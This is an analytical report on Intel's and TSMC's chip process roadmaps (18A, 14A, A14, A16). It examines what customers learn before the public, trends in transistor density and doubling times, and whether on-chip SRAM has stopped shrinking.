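18A reached volume production in the first half of 2026. In January, Tan said that yields were in line with Intel's plans but "still below where I want them to be". In April, Tan and Zinsner said that the laptop chips were in a full production ramp and that yields were ahead of internal projections. In July, they reported that output was about 25% above target, that several laptop products were in volume production and that Intel had launched its first 18A server processor.

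Intel was still vague about cost. Zinsner said in July that the cost of making the main version of Panther Lake had fallen by roughly 50% since the start of the year. He did not give the starting cost, and early production on a new node is always expensive, so his figure does not show whether an 18A transistor costs less than an older one. In October, Hsiao noted in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026) that lower manufacturing costs were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds. The foundry's quarterly operating loss had fallen from $2.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $1.9 billion, a slow improvement for a business whose newest process was ahead of plan.

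Intel was also still having trouble with an older node, Intel 3. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reported that Tan named the node's yield and the time its wafers spent in the factory among three reasons Intel could not meet demand in the third quarter of 2026. Intel had planned to have the process ready in 2023.

### 14A and the customers who have seen it

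Intel's next node, 14A, is not yet in production. Its design kit reached version 0.9 in October 2026, as Tan had forecast in July. Intel had checked the kit's rules and models against real test chips, according to Killian's *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (2026). At an investor conference in early December, Zinsner said version 1.0 would follow soon, and a colleague confirmed that Intel would begin risk production for its own products in 2027. Risk production means making the first wafers before the process has passed all its tests. 凤凰网's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026), which reported these remarks, says 14A is expected to deliver 15 to 20% more performance than the previous generation at the same power, or use 25 to 35% less power at the same performance. These figures don't measure density or cost.

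Zinsner has also said that 14A's defect density, the number of flaws per unit of area, was dropping faster than Intel expected. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes him as saying "we have not seen this performance since 22nm". Intel started production at 22 nanometres in 2011, so his statement implies that defects fell more slowly on every major process since then, including 14 nanometres and 18A. Intel's executives had not offered that comparison when they were promoting those processes.

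Intel's securities filings have been more cautious than its speeches. According to an article carried by Webull, Intel's filing for the first quarter of 2026 made further investment in 14A depend on "meaningful external customer commitments". In the remarks for the same quarter, Tan said 14A was ahead of where 18A had been at a similar stage. Three months later, Intel committed to high-volume production in 2028, and Tan cited demand for Intel's own products as well as progress with outside customers.

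Those outside customers are useful to a forecaster because they have read the design kits. If 14A is as good as Intel says, they should eventually order it. 凤凰网 reports that Tesla has confirmed it will use 14A for Terafab, a chip-making project that Intel is supporting with Elon Musk's companies. It also reports that Nvidia, Apple and others are said to be evaluating the process, but an evaluation costs a company little. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, observed that the October earnings release did not identify a new high-volume customer for 14A. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers provided $293 million of the foundry's $5.8 billion in revenue, or about 5%, and Intel's own product divisions provided the rest. A lack of orders is only weak evidence against the process, because a chip designer might avoid even a good one if moving a design from TSMC is expensive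 or if it remembers Intel's delays at 10 nanometres.

### Warning signs outsiders could see

There were public signs of the 10-nanometre delay well before April 2018. Each time the process slipped, Intel filled the gap with another 14-nanometre product, beginning with Kaby Lake in 2015. At the 2017 event it also announced the end of tick-tock and said that improved versions of each node, labelled "+" and "++", would fill the years between new ones. Repeated refreshes like these suggest a delay, because a company has less need for them when its next node is on time.

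Intel also proposed at that event that the industry compare nodes by logic transistors per square millimetre, using a weighted average of a simple cell and a complex one. EEJournal rightly thought this more reasonable than node names. By this measure, Intel's existing 14-nanometre process also looked equal to its rivals' coming 10-nanometre ones, and Intel claimed a three-year lead on that basis. EEJournal compared the proposal to a losing baseball team asking to count hits instead of runs. It tested the claimed lead by looking at programmable chips, which both Intel and TSMC's customer Xilinx sold. Intel's 14-nanometre versions were only just starting to ship, long after Xilinx had shipped its own on TSMC's 16-nanometre process.

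The most informative figure on Intel's later nodes came out only in January 2026, when Zinsner said that wafers made with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) had grown from less than 1% of Intel's output in 2023 to more than 10% in 2025. EUV can print small features in fewer passes, and Intel 4, launched in 2023, was Intel's first process to use it. Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A together were still a small part of production in 2025. Anyone who judged Intel's progress by the number of nodes it declared ready would have greatly overestimated how many advanced chips it was making.

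### A trillion transistors in a package

In December 2022 Intel set a goal of a trillion transistors in one package, which did not depend on any one node. Its announcement, reproduced by TheLostSwede in *Intel Research Fuels Moore's Law* (2022), gives the date as 2030 in the headline and as "in the next decade" in the opening sentence. Five years earlier Intel had defended Moore's law in terms of density and cost per transistor, and Feldman, in *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moores Law* (2017), had already accused it of recasting the law to allow for slower shrinking. Intel was now counting transistors per package, which can increase without any gain in density.

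Intel's largest processor at the time, Ponte Vecchio, had just over 100 billion transistors spread across dozens of small chips. Reaching ten times as many by 2030 would mean doubling the count every 2.4 years. A sceptical reader commenting below the announcement called this "physically and realistically impossible" because Nvidia's newest graphics chip had only 76 billion, but that was the count for a single chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two chips in one package, and its successor, Rubin, has 1.6 times as many, or about 330 billion. That increase implies growth of 26% a year. If it continues, a package will hold about 840 billion transistors by 2030, so a company could plausibly reach a trillion a year or so late.

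Whether anyone has reached the trillion-transistor goal also depends on whether transistors in memory count. The main version of Ponte Vecchio came with 128 gigabytes of memory inside the package. That memory uses one transistor per bit, or about 1.1 trillion in total. If those count, Intel had met its goal a month before announcing it, but it presumably meant only the processor's own transistors.

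## TSMC's A14 and A16 processes: what customers learn before the public

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Papermaster of AMD learned about future nodes mostly from foundries, chiefly TSMC, which shares confidential plans with its customers. TSMC's A14 process, the successor to N2, shows how early customers get this information and how much of it also reaches the public. By December 2026, outsiders had known A14's production date and the rough size of its gains for twenty months. They still lacked its detailed design rules and had no good way to find out its price or its yield on real products.

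### A14 from announcement to production

TSMC announced A14 in April 2025 at its North American symposium. In its press release, TSMC (2025) promised up to 15% more speed than N2 at the same power, or up to 30% less power at the same speed. It also promised logic more than 20% denser than N2's, with production starting in 2028. The announcement was public, and TSMC (2025) counted more than 6,900 visitors at its symposiums around the world that year.

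The table below counts back from October 2028, the middle of the half-year in which TSMC plans to begin volume production.

| Date | What became or becomes public | Years before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A14's name, expected gains and production year | 3.5 |
| April 2026 | Transistors above 85% of target performance, memory test chip yield above 80% | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | Both figures close to 90%, customers already sending in designs | 2.25 |
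| October 2026 | More customers engaged than N2 had at the same stage, size of the memory cell | 2 |
| November 2026 | Version 0.9 of the design kit ready | 1.9 |
| December 2026 | Technical paper at the IEDM conference | 1.8 |
| Second half of 2027 | Start of risk production (planned) | about 1 |
| Second half of 2028 | Start of volume production (planned) | 0 |

The last two dates are from 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the design kit. According to 권's *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (2026), TSMC's talk is on 14 December at IEDM, an annual meeting on electronic devices in San Francisco. Seven weeks before the talk, 快科技 published one of the paper's details, the size of the memory cell, in *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026).

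TSMC's forecast for A14 has hardly changed since its 2025 press release. According to 권, the abstract for the December paper gives a speed gain of 10 to 15% or a power saving of 25 to 30%, and a chip density about 20% higher. In November TSMC gave 14% and 23%, but it was comparing A14 with N2P, an improved version of N2. Someone who had read only the press release would have much the same idea of how good A14 should be. The later updates mostly showed that development was going to plan.

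Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* compares A14's progress with N2's. In April 2023, about two and a half years before N2 entered volume production, the yield on its 256-megabit memory test chip was above 50%. A14's was above 80% about as long before its planned volume production. A likely reason for the higher yield is that A14 is TSMC's second process, after N2, to use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps all the way around thin sheets of silicon.

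But a test chip's yield is a poor guide to a product's yield. TSMC has published a density of about 37 megabits per square millimetre for memory on its 2-nanometre process, in a paper listed in the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). At that density, 256 megabits cover about 7 square millimetres. If random defects ruin one in ten blocks of that size, only about 22% of chips measuring 100 square millimetres would work, and almost none of the very large chips that Nvidia sells. These estimates are too low as forecasts, because memory is packed more tightly than most circuits, designers add spare parts, and TSMC has two more years to remove defects. Even so, outsiders can learn little about the cost of an A14 processor from the "close to 90%" figure.

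### What the design kits contain

Foundries release process design kits in numbered versions. Design & Reuse's *TSMC opens its 1.4nm A14 node to chip designs* describes version 0.9 as the stage at which the industry considers a kit stable enough for real designs. A TSMC speaker announced A14's version 0.9 at a workshop in Munich on 24 November 2026. The summary of *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) takes that version as a sign that the process is generally ready for production as well. That seems too strong, because risk production is still at least seven months away.

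Much less is public about the versions before 0.9, so this paragraph is partly inference. A foundry can't measure transistors it hasn't made yet, so the first versions of a kit must rest on simulations and targets, which the foundry replaces with measurements as test wafers come back. Customers can use an early version to estimate a chip's size and power, compare possible designs and lay out test circuits. They would be unwise to finish a product with it, because a changed rule could force them to redraw large parts of the chip. Version 1.0 normally settles the rules for production.

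Customers clearly had usable A14 kits well before November. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers' tape-outs were under way and ahead of schedule. A tape-out is the delivery of a finished design to the foundry, which is impossible without design rules. These designs were probably test chips, since the kit was still four months from version 0.9. Suppliers had early access too. 快科技 reports that Cadence and Synopsys, which make chip-design software, had certified complete sets of A14 tools on an Arm processor core by the time TSMC announced version 0.9.

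TSMC has documented a longer lead, three years, for some car chips. In an April 2026 press release, TSMC (2026) reports that customers began designing in 2023 for N3A, an automotive process that enters production in 2026. But N3A is a variant of the basic N3 process, which had been in production since late 2022, so the node was not secret when those customers began designing for it.

### What large customers probably also know

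A company planning a processor for 2028 also needs to know roughly what the chip will cost and how many it can get. Wei said in July that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and the products for it, prepare the factories and reach high volume. For that reason, he said, TSMC plans capacity with its customers and has "a very good idea" of their product plans for the next several years.

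Joint planning is documented, but Wei described only the information that customers give to TSMC. Large customers presumably get information back, such as an expected wafer price, a forecast of defect rates and their likely share of the output. They can also check some of this themselves by having TSMC make test chips. Huang has said that Nvidia has no legal contract with TSMC, so even TSMC's largest customers may have only an expected price for future wafers rather than a fixed quote.

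| Information | Do customers get it early? | Does the public get it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules and transistor models | Yes, in the design kit | Partly, when analysts take finished chips apart |
| Expected speed, power and density | Yes, and they can test it on their own designs | Yes, as gains over an older node |
| Defect rates and product yield | Probably | Seldom as absolute figures |
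| Wafer price | Probably, at least as an estimate | Only through leaks and analysts' estimates |
| Capacity for each customer | Probably, for their own share | Rarely |

Customers don't see everything either. A designer can learn little from its own quote about what its rivals pay or how many wafers they have reserved. Faisal (2026) points out in *TSMC Opens Its 1.4nm A14 Chip Node for Design* that TSMC has not said which companies are testing the A14 kit.

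### What a published paper leaves out

According to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), the A14 paper gives a memory cell area of less than 0.017 square micrometres and a spacing of 4.5 micrometres for the connections between stacked chips. These are real measurements, unlike the node's name. TSMC reports only that yield is in line with expectations. Like the phrase "ahead of schedule" from April 2025, this doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know what TSMC expected.

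The conference summary of TSMC's paper on A16, another new process, similarly gives 8 to 10% more speed than N2P, or 15 to 20% less power, and 8 to 10% more density. At the same conference, companies published actual dimensions for research devices. Samsung reported 42 nanometres between gates for an experimental design that stacks one transistor on another, and Intel reported 45 for its version. One plausible reason is that the dimensions of a laboratory device help competitors less than those of next year's product.

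Density gains stated relative to an older node are still useful. Once N2 chips are on sale, analysts can measure their density, multiply it by TSMC's ratio to estimate A14's, and check the estimate when A14 chips arrive. They can't do this for cost, because examining a chip doesn't reveal the price of its wafer. An executive's private knowledge therefore matters more for claims about cost per transistor than for claims about density.

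### Two production dates for A16

A16 is a version of N2P that delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC calls this Super Power Rail and intends it mainly for AI and other data-centre processors. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* listed A16 for high-volume manufacturing in the second half of 2026. In October 2025, TSMC was still keeping to that schedule, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

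On 22 April 2026 TSMC showed customers a roadmap with A16 in 2027. But on 30 April the organisers of the VLSI Symposium published their summary of TSMC's technical paper, which listed A16 mass production as "slated for Q4'26".

Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, had already explained the change at the April event. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), he said that A16 would be ready for production in 2026, but that the "actual product ramp depends on customers" and TSMC expected volume production to begin in 2027. On this account, TSMC moved the date on its roadmap to match its customers' plans, not because the process was delayed.

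N2 entered volume production months before it brought in noticeable revenue. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that N2 had entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, however, the older nodes from 7 to 3 nanometres still accounted for all of TSMC's revenue from advanced nodes after rounding. N2 contributed 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter. If A14 follows the same pattern after a start in late 2028, it won't bring in noticeable revenue until about the middle of 2029.

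Zhang's explanation doesn't settle everything. The conference summary puts "mass production" in 2026, a stronger term than "ready". Tom's Hardware used the same heading, high-volume manufacturing, for both the 2026 date in its first table and the 2027 date in its second, and called the change "technically a slip". TSMC may have meant readiness all along. Customers may also have postponed their A16 products, or decided that delivering power from the back of the chip wasn't yet worth the extra cost. But outsiders would have seen much the same thing if the process itself had a problem.

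A company designing a chip for A16 would have known at least its own launch date, probably months before the roadmap changed. That date is valuable for forecasting which AI processors will ship in 2027. It matters far less to a ten-year forecast, in which a density gain of 8 to 10% arrives one year late.

### NanoIC's public A14 kit and other substitutes

Outsiders can get a design kit with A14 in its name, but it comes from NanoIC rather than TSMC. NanoIC is a European project for testing future chip technology, coordinated by the Belgian research institute imec. In February 2026, nearly ten months before TSMC's version 0.9, NanoIC (2026) released what it calls an A14 pathfinding kit. The kit has 162 standard cells and works with Cadence and Synopsys software. Universities, research organisations, start-ups and companies in Europe can apply for it through the Europractice service if they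 sign a licence agreement.

The main difference is that an ordinary kit describes an existing technology, while a pathfinding kit uses predictive models of a future one, as Anita Farokhnejad, who manages the work on these kits at imec, explained in SEMI's *NanoIC Pilot Line* (2025). No factory will make a product from NanoIC's A14 rules. NanoIC's A14 also differs from TSMC's by bringing power in from the back of the wafer, a feature TSMC will add with A12, a version of A14 due in 2029.

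NanoIC's reported 18% saving in area doesn't confirm the density TSMC promises for its A14, although the figures nearly match. The saving is relative to NanoIC's own N2 kit, and fitting the same circuit into 82% of the area gives 1.22 times the density, almost exactly TSMC's figure. But NanoIC gets this saving by moving the power connections off the front, where TSMC's A14 leaves them. The power savings also differ widely, at 7% for NanoIC and 25 to 30% for TSMC. A university team can use NanoIC's kit to see how design rules at this scale affect a real circuit and to judge whether a promised gain is plausible, but not to learn TSMC's yields, prices or dates.

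Outsiders can learn a little about cost from TSMC's financial disclosures. In July 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the rapid expansion of N2 would lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. This shows that early N2 wafers earn a lower margin than the company average, but not whether the reason is low yield, expensive equipment or the price.

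Public information is much better on how many transistors will fit in a package. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure. According to a press release, it plans a package with 14 times that chip's area for 2028, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. That is a 2.5-fold increase in package area in about two years, much larger than A14's 20% gain in density.

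### How many years ahead a customer can see

Customers were sending in A14 designs at least two years before planned volume production, and they must have had earlier versions of the kit for some time before that. Killian reported that the kit for Intel's rival 14A process also reached version 0.9 about two years before planned volume production. A customer with the A14 kit can also tell roughly what TSMC's A13, due in 2029, will offer, because A13 is a slightly shrunken A14 with compatible design rules. In December 2026, a large customer therefore had detailed information on what it could buy until about 2029.

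Beyond that, customers have TSMC's targets and their conversations with the company. Wei said that developing a process like A14, building the factories and expanding production takes five to seven years. A process that TSMC begins developing now would therefore be in volume production between 2031 and 2033. TSMC's engineers must already be working on nodes for the early 2030s, and its largest customers have probably heard roughly what those nodes should offer. Those expectations would be goals for transistors that TSMC can't yet make reliably. Production dates can also slip badly even after an executive has held up a working chip, as happened with Intel's 10-nanometre process.

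The public roadmap also runs to 2029. Customers may see a year or two further than everyone else, and they see much more detail about the years before then. A few public statements reach into the next decade. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC would start using High-NA lithography, which uses more expensive machines to print finer lines, in 2030, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). That is a plan to buy equipment and includes no density or cost figures.

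TSMC also presents some of its long-range research openly. Gianfagna (2025) reports in *TSMC Describes Technology Innovation Beyond A14* on a talk by TSMC's Yuh-Jier Mii about stacked transistors, which the company first demonstrated in 2023, and channels made from materials a few atoms thick. Outsiders asking whether transistors can keep shrinking after A14 would start with the same research as customers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

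An executive who says in late 2026 that transistors will cost more in 2029 may well be relying on a price estimate that outsiders can't see. If he says it about 2031, he might be relying on a foundry's target. If he says it about 2035, he is extrapolating from past nodes and published research, which outsiders can also do.

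## TSMC's published density figures and the claim that on-chip memory stopped shrinking

Outsiders can check claims about density by comparing the gains TSMC promises with finished chips. TSMC's own figures show that transistors are still getting smaller, but that the density of a whole chip now takes about ten years to double, compared with about three at the pace of 2018 to 2020. Part of the slowdown comes from on-chip memory, whose cells were no smaller in TSMC's 2025 process than in its 2020 one. If TSMC's A14 process turns out as the company has described it, this memory will shrink again, contrary to some commentators' conclusion that it had stopped for good.

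### Logic density and chip density

TSMC publishes two kinds of density figure. Logic density covers only the circuits that calculate. Chip density covers an imaginary chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (on-chip memory) and 20% analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals. SRAM and analogue circuits usually shrink less than logic, so chip density rises more slowly than logic density.

| Change of node | Logic density | Chip density | Volume production of the newer node |
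|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 3 times | no figure | 2018 |
| N7 to N5 | 1.84 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times (different mix) | first half of 2020 |
| N5 to N3, first version | 1.7 times | no figure | end of 2022 |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | late 2023 |
| N3E to N3P | no figure | 1.04 times | second half of 2024 |
| N3E to N2 | 1.2 times | 1.15 times | late 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | no figure | 1.07 to 1.10 times | 2027 |
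| N2 to A14 | 1.23 times | about 1.2 times | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06 times | no figure | 2029 |
| A16 to A12 | "denser" | "denser" | 2029 |

TSMC's website lists the logic gains for N7 and N3E. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives the gain for the first version of N3, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* gives the chip figures for N3E and N3P. The entries for A16, A14, A13 and A12 come from Tom's Hardware's account of TSMC's 2026 symposium. The logic figure listed for N2 is for N2P, which follows the same design rules.

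According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*, TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap said that a typical phone processor would take up 35 to 40% less area when moved from N7 to N5, which means 1.5 to 1.7 times the density. But his typical processor was 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analogue, so it had a larger share of logic, which shrinks best, than the hypothetical chip TSMC now uses for its density figures.

Even specialists confuse logic density with chip density. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) called the gains of 1.6 and 1.7 times at the 3-nanometre node "chip-level" scaling, but they apply only to logic. On one page of its website, TSMC says that N2P raises "transistor density by around 20%" over N3E, without saying which density it means. On another page, it gives separate figures of 1.2 times for logic and 1.15 for the chip. An executive could correctly quote TSMC's figures to say that N3E is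 60% denser than N5, using logic density, or 30% denser, using chip density.

### How long a doubling takes

The nodes did not arrive at equal intervals, so their gains are easier to compare as doubling times. A doubling time is the number of years between two nodes, multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of the gain. If A14 arrives in October 2028, in the middle of the half-year that 快科技 reported, it will follow N2 by 2.9 years, and the doubling time will be 2.9 × 0.693 ÷ 0.182, or 11 years.

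| Change of node | Years between | Doubling time, logic density | Doubling time, chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2 | 2.3 years | about 3 years |
| N5 to N3E | 3.5 | 5 years | 9 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2 | 8 years | 10 years |
| N2 to A14 | 2.9 | 10 years | 11 years |

The evidence supports only a rough doubling time of about ten years for the last row. If TSMC's "about 20%" covers anything from 15 to 25%, the doubling time is between 9 and 14 years. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* also cites a report that production could begin in the first half of 2028, which would cut the central estimate to about 9 years.

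The choice of node matters more for the N3 generation, because counting its first version instead of N3E makes the slowdown look later and more sudden. The first version came less than three years after N5 and had 1.7 times its logic density, a doubling time of about three and a half years. But that density required so many expensive printing steps that TSMC relaxed the dimensions for N3E, which most customers preferred.

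From N5 to A14, a period of eight and a half years, chip density rises by a factor of about 1.8 and logic density by a factor of about 2.4. Moore's 1975 pace, a doubling every two years, would have given a factor of 19.

Doubling times account for how often TSMC releases nodes, which a comparison of single steps does not. In the comments below the Tom's Hardware article, one reader contrasted A14's 1.2-times density gain with the 2.1 times that he said the industry gained between 45 and 32 nanometres. Another then objected that this was unfair to TSMC, which now releases nodes more often, with smaller gains in each. Including the extra nodes doesn't change the result. A13 adds about 6% to A14's density roughly a year later, and at that rate density doubles every 12 years.

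Density is rising no faster on the nodes meant for AI processors. TSMC has given no numbers for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, density would rise by a factor of about 1.3 from N2 in 2025, through A16, to A12 in 2029. At that rate, it would again take about ten years to double.

These figures help quantify some of the vaguer promises. TSMC's marketing head wrote in 2019 that Moore's law was about density and that many years of shrinking lay ahead, and so far he has been right. But if Kevin Zhang meant density when he said that TSMC could keep up its present rate of improvement beyond A14, he was promising 6 or 7% a year, much less than the 25% a year that Jensen Huang gave for Moore's law in April 2026.

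### Densities of real chips

TSMC's published density gains are targets for chips that it designed on paper. An outsider can find a product's density by dividing its transistor count by its area. Nvidia published both figures for the A100 and H100. Apple announces transistor counts, and analysts measure the chips' areas.

| Chip | Process | Transistors | Area in mm² | Millions of transistors per mm² |
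|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | N7 | 54.2 billion | 826 | 66 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5-nanometre family | 80 billion | 814 | 98 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (2024), each of two chips | 5-nanometre family | 104 billion | 800 to 858, assumed | 121 to 130 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026), each of two chips | 3-nanometre family | about 166 billion | 800 to 858, assumed | 194 to 208 |
| Apple A14 (2020) | N5 | 11.8 billion | 88 | 134 |
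| Apple M1 Max (2021) | N5 | 57 billion | 425 | 134 |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | N3, first version | 19 billion | 104 | 183 |

Apple's A14 is a phone processor, unrelated to TSMC's A14 process. The areas for Blackwell and Rubin are assumptions. Nvidia has described the chips as about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a limit of 858 square millimetres. If some of Rubin's transistors sit on separate small chips for input and output, its main chips are less dense than the table shows.

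The density gains from the first steps fell well short of TSMC's logic figures. TSMC promised that N5 would have 1.84 times the logic density of N7, but the H100 is 1.5 times as dense as the A100. SemiAnalysis calculated almost the same gain for Apple in *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*, which found the A14 to be 1.49 times as dense as Apple's previous phone processor.

SemiAnalysis blamed SRAM, which became only 1.35 times denser between N7 and N5. Yeap's typical phone processor provides a test. Dividing each part's share of the old chip by its gain in density (1.84 for logic, 1.35 for SRAM and 1.2 for analogue) gives 0.33 + 0.22 + 0.08, or 63% of the old area, which makes the whole chip 1.58 times as dense. SRAM and analogue circuits therefore account for most of the gap between 1.84 and 1.49, but not all of it.

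Some of the rest may come from the cells designers choose. Foundries offer these standard blocks of logic in several heights, and the taller ones are faster but take up more space. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimates that N3E's shortest cells hold about 216 million transistors per square millimetre, medium ones 183 million and the tallest 124 million. A processor built for speed could have less than 60% of the node's best density even if TSMC had met every target. Wiring also forces designers to leave gaps between cells.

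Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* argues instead that analysts had the wrong density figure for the node. They had expected N5 to reach about 171 million transistors per square millimetre, an estimate that appears in WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* (2019). Apple's A14 and M1 Max and Huawei's Kirin 9000 all fell far below it. Earlier phone processors had come close to the calculated density of their nodes, so Angstronomics concluded that the N5 calculation was wrong. WikiChip Fuse's later work supports this. In 2023 it estimated that N3E's density of 216 million was 1.56 times the previous logic density, which implies about 138 million for N5.

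Angstronomics was probably right about how dense N5 is. If N5's logic has 138 million transistors per square millimetre, Apple's 134 million is not disappointing. SemiAnalysis's explanation still helps explain the gain from one node to the next, because TSMC expected a whole chip to shrink less than its logic.

Nvidia's later chips don't clearly fall short of TSMC's published density gains. Blackwell is roughly 25 to 30% denser than the H100, although TSMC makes both on versions of its 5-nanometre technology, so most of that gain must have come from design and small refinements of the process. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell. Nvidia's density roughly tripled between the A100 and Rubin, which nearly matches the 3.1-fold increase from multiplying TSMC's gains for N5, N3E and N3P (1.84 × 1.6 × 1.04).

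Tripling in six years is about 20% a year, so Huang's figure of 25% describes the recent past of Nvidia's products fairly well. The nodes that Nvidia can buy next offer much smaller gains, and a forecaster who extended his 25% to the end of the decade would need another source of transistors, most obviously larger packages. Transistors per package grew about 35% a year between the A100 and Rubin, because Nvidia began putting two large chips in each.

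In September 2022, Huang told HotHardware that moving from Samsung's process to TSMC's had gained Nvidia about 15%. Published transistor counts also show that he must have meant something other than density. Nvidia's largest graphics chip on the Samsung process had 28.3 billion transistors in 628 square millimetres. Its successor had 76.3 billion in 609, which is 2.8 times the density, an increase more than ten times as large as 15%.

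### A memory cell that stayed the same size

An SRAM bit cell stores one bit in a loop of four transistors and uses two more to connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in millions of these cells, because fetching data from separate memory chips takes far more time and energy.

In 2019 TSMC gave the area of the smallest SRAM bit cell in its N5 process as 0.021 square micrometres. It originally promised that N3 would have 1.2 times N5's SRAM density. At the IEDM conference in December 2022, TSMC reported a cell of 0.0199 square micrometres for the first version of N3, only 5% smaller than N5's. The cell in N3E, a later version, was 0.021 square micrometres, the same as N5's.

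WikiChip Fuse asked in the title of its article on the conference whether this was the death of SRAM. It concluded that the historical rate of shrinking was over, but still expected TSMC and other foundries to produce somewhat denser memory. Some of that caution was lost as the story spread. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* included the words "No SRAM Scaling Implies More Expensive CPUs and GPUs".

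Memory stalled while logic kept shrinking because designers had a way to shrink logic cells that did not work for SRAM. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* explains that they made logic cells shorter by using fewer of the upright fins that then carried the current, which compensated for the slower shrinking of other dimensions. The densest SRAM bit cells already had only one fin per transistor, so designers could not remove any.

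WikiChip Fuse illustrated the effect with an imaginary chip of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM would occupy 17.6% of the chip's area on TSMC's N16 process, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3. The true shares would be higher, because WikiChip Fuse allowed 12.6 square millimetres for the SRAM, whereas four billion transistors make 667 million bit cells, which at 0.021 square micrometres each need 14 square millimetres even without supporting circuits. The problem is worst for designers who put very large amounts of SRAM on a chip, as some AI start-ups do.

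Chipmakers could add SRAM without shrinking its cells or enlarging the processor. AMD, for example, began bonding a separate memory chip on top of its processors in 2022.

SRAM stopped shrinking at TSMC but not at Intel, so the stall was also less general than the headlines suggested. Intel's bit cell shrank from 0.0312 square micrometres on Intel 7 to 0.024 on Intel 4 and 0.021 on 18A. Intel had started with much larger cells, so 18A, its 2025 process, only matched the cell that TSMC had introduced in 2020.

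### Denser memory without smaller cells

In late 2024 TSMC prepared a conference paper on N2. Its abstract, on TSMC's *Logic* page, mentions the "densest SRAM macro of ~38Mb/mm2". A macro is a complete block of memory, including the circuits that select, read and write the cells. The abstract does not give the cell size.

Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* nevertheless reported that N2's bit cell had shrunk to about 0.0175 square micrometres. The article did not show where this number came from, but scaling N3E's cell by the ratio of the two nodes' densities gives nearly the same result. Tom's Hardware listed N3E at 31.8 megabits per square millimetre with a cell of 0.021 square micrometres. At N2's density of 38, the cell would be 0.021 × 31.8 ÷ 38, or 0.0176. This holds only if cells take up the same share of the macro on both nodes.

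The same assumption then made Intel look bad. Intel had disclosed a cell of 0.021 square micrometres for 18A, so Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gave 18A the same density as N3E, 31.8 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 38 for N2. Intel was trying to win customers for 18A at the time, and this was one of the few numbers available for comparing the two processes.

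Intel and TSMC both presented their on-chip memory at the ISSCC conference in February 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that each company's densest blocks held 38.1 megabits per square millimetre and used a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, so Intel matched TSMC on both measures. TSMC's cell had not shrunk since N5.

Density can rise without a smaller cell if the cells fill more of the block. If cells of 0.021 square micrometres covered a whole square millimetre, 47.6 million of them would fit. At 38.1 million, N2's cells fill 80% of the block, and the supporting circuits take up the rest. IEEE Spectrum put TSMC's improvement at 12%, which implies that cells filled only about 71% of the block on the previous node. WikiChip Fuse estimated N3E's density at 31.8 megabits per square millimetre, counting 1,048,576 bits to a megabit,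 which assumes that cells fill about 70% of the block. That share was about right for N3E but too low for N2.

LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains how TSMC saved the space. Each column of cells shares a wire called a bitline, with circuits at its end for reading and writing. Switched-off transistors still leak a little current onto this wire. If a column is too long, the combined leakage obscures the signal from the cell being read. N2's new nanosheet transistors have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current, so TSMC could attach 512 cells to a bitline instead of 256 and use fewer supporting circuits for the same number of bits. Longer bitlines are also harder to charge, so TSMC moved some of the write circuits to the far end of the array.

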